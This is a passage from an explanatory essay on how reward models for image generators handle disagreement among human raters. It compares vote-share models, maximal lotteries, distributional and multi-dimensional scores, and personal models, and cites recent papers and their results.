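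The second reply therefore leaves open whether a common order exists, because the same split votes could come from people who share one or from two groups with firm and opposite tastes. A third reply is that a score can still be right or wrong about the population. The 55 percent is a fact that a model can estimate well or badly, even if neither group is mistaken about the images.

That last reply seems right, so disagreement shows only that, for some pairs, no single answer is correct for everyone. Facts about the group remain, such as its vote shares and average ratings, but these can favour different images. With more data, a developer could measure each fact more accurately but would still have to choose which one to use.

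Asking people more informative questions would at least show which kind of disagreement they have. Halpern and colleagues review results showing that, under certain assumptions about how tastes vary, two comparisons per person can distinguish indifference from two opposed camps, which one comparison cannot do. Asking people to pick the best of three options can also reveal much more than asking them to choose between two, and response times may indicate how strong a preference is.

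### Alternatives to a single score

| Output | What it keeps | What it leaves to be decided |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted vote share for each pair | Close calls and cycles | Which image or generator to choose |
| A range of scores for each image | How divisive the image is | How much to penalise divisive images |
| Separate scores for separate qualities | Conflicts between qualities | How much each quality counts |
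| A score for each person | Stable individual taste | Whose taste counts when people share an image |

**Vote shares.** A model that takes both images as input and predicts the vote share can represent the cycle at the start of this section, but choosing an image still requires a rule for resolving the three contradictory majorities. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues for choosing at random, with probabilities such that no alternative would beat the lottery on average. In the example, the lottery picks A 50 percent of the time, C 30 percent and B only 20 percent, even though B has the highest Borda count.

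A generator can use such a lottery easily, because it makes a new image each time. When one image beats all others, the lottery always picks it. Halpern and colleagues also report that no method based on one comparison per person can guarantee a smaller worst-case loss in average satisfaction. But the lottery doesn't produce a ranking, so a benchmark would still need another rule to order its generators.

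An image that everyone rates 3 out of 5 has the same average as one that half the people rate 1 and half rate 5. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore proposed a model that predicts a distribution of scores for each option. HPSv3 similarly predicts a mean and a spread for each image. When the distributions are normal, neither model can represent a cycle, where most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because the image with the higher mean always gets more than half of the predicted votes.

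The researchers tested their method on chatbot answers, using a dataset in which some choices were for the more helpful answer and others for the less harmful one. They then ranked answers by a low percentile of the predicted distribution instead of its mean. With this change, one version of the model preferred a harmful answer on 13.4 percent of test prompts, down from 32.1 percent, and its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2 percent. Ranking images this way would favour those that few people dislike, which might make a generator's style even blander.

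A predicted spread of ratings doesn't always measure disagreement between people. In *Z-Reward*, Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026) predict a distribution of ratings for each of four qualities, but most of their training images have only one rating. They describe the predicted distribution as the model's uncertainty rather than an observed spread of opinions. Each test image has several ratings, but they drop the highest and lowest before combining the rest. This protects against careless ratings but also removes ratings from the people with the most unusual taste.

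*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) provides stronger evidence from text. It compares predicted distributions with repeated human ratings of the same answers. The predictions more often had more than one peak when the human ratings were more polarised.

*Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) describes MPS, a model that takes the chosen quality as an input and so can give the same image different scores for different purposes. Three annotators judged each pair of images in its dataset on four dimensions. Jin and colleagues use written standards for text–image alignment, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility. Under such standards, a slight improvement that everyone notices can add half a point to the score, whereas a Bradley–Terry model would give the two images very different scores.

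Separate scores show that one image is prettier and the other more faithful, but someone has to choose between them. VisionReward learns its weights from human choices with the same logistic loss as a Bradley–Terry model, so the trade-off still comes from pooled votes. For training generators, Xu and colleagues also use a stricter rule that keeps a pair only if one image is at least as good on every dimension. This avoids setting weights, but if five qualities varied independently and never tied, only one pair in 16 would qualify.

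Current practice combines a general preference score with separate rewards for specific criteria. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a Bradley–Terry scorer trained on about 5 million votes on images from more than 100 generators. This score covers general visual quality and doesn't explicitly check whether the image follows the prompt. The training also uses separate rewards for including what the prompt requests and for leaving out what it doesn't, as well as a penalty for known kinds of reward hacking.

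A personal model scores images for each individual, so it can give the person who wrote the noisy prompt a noisy image and someone else a clean one without resolving their disagreement. It still has to separate a person's lasting taste from what they want on a particular occasion. For example, someone who usually likes bright pictures may need a gloomy one for a book cover.

Personal scores still have to be combined when many people will see the same image, or when a developer has to choose one generator for all users. Halpern and colleagues give an example in which one option is worth 2 to everybody, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but multiplying people's scores ranks the first option higher, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. Even complete knowledge of each person's taste wouldn't settle whether to average or multiply.
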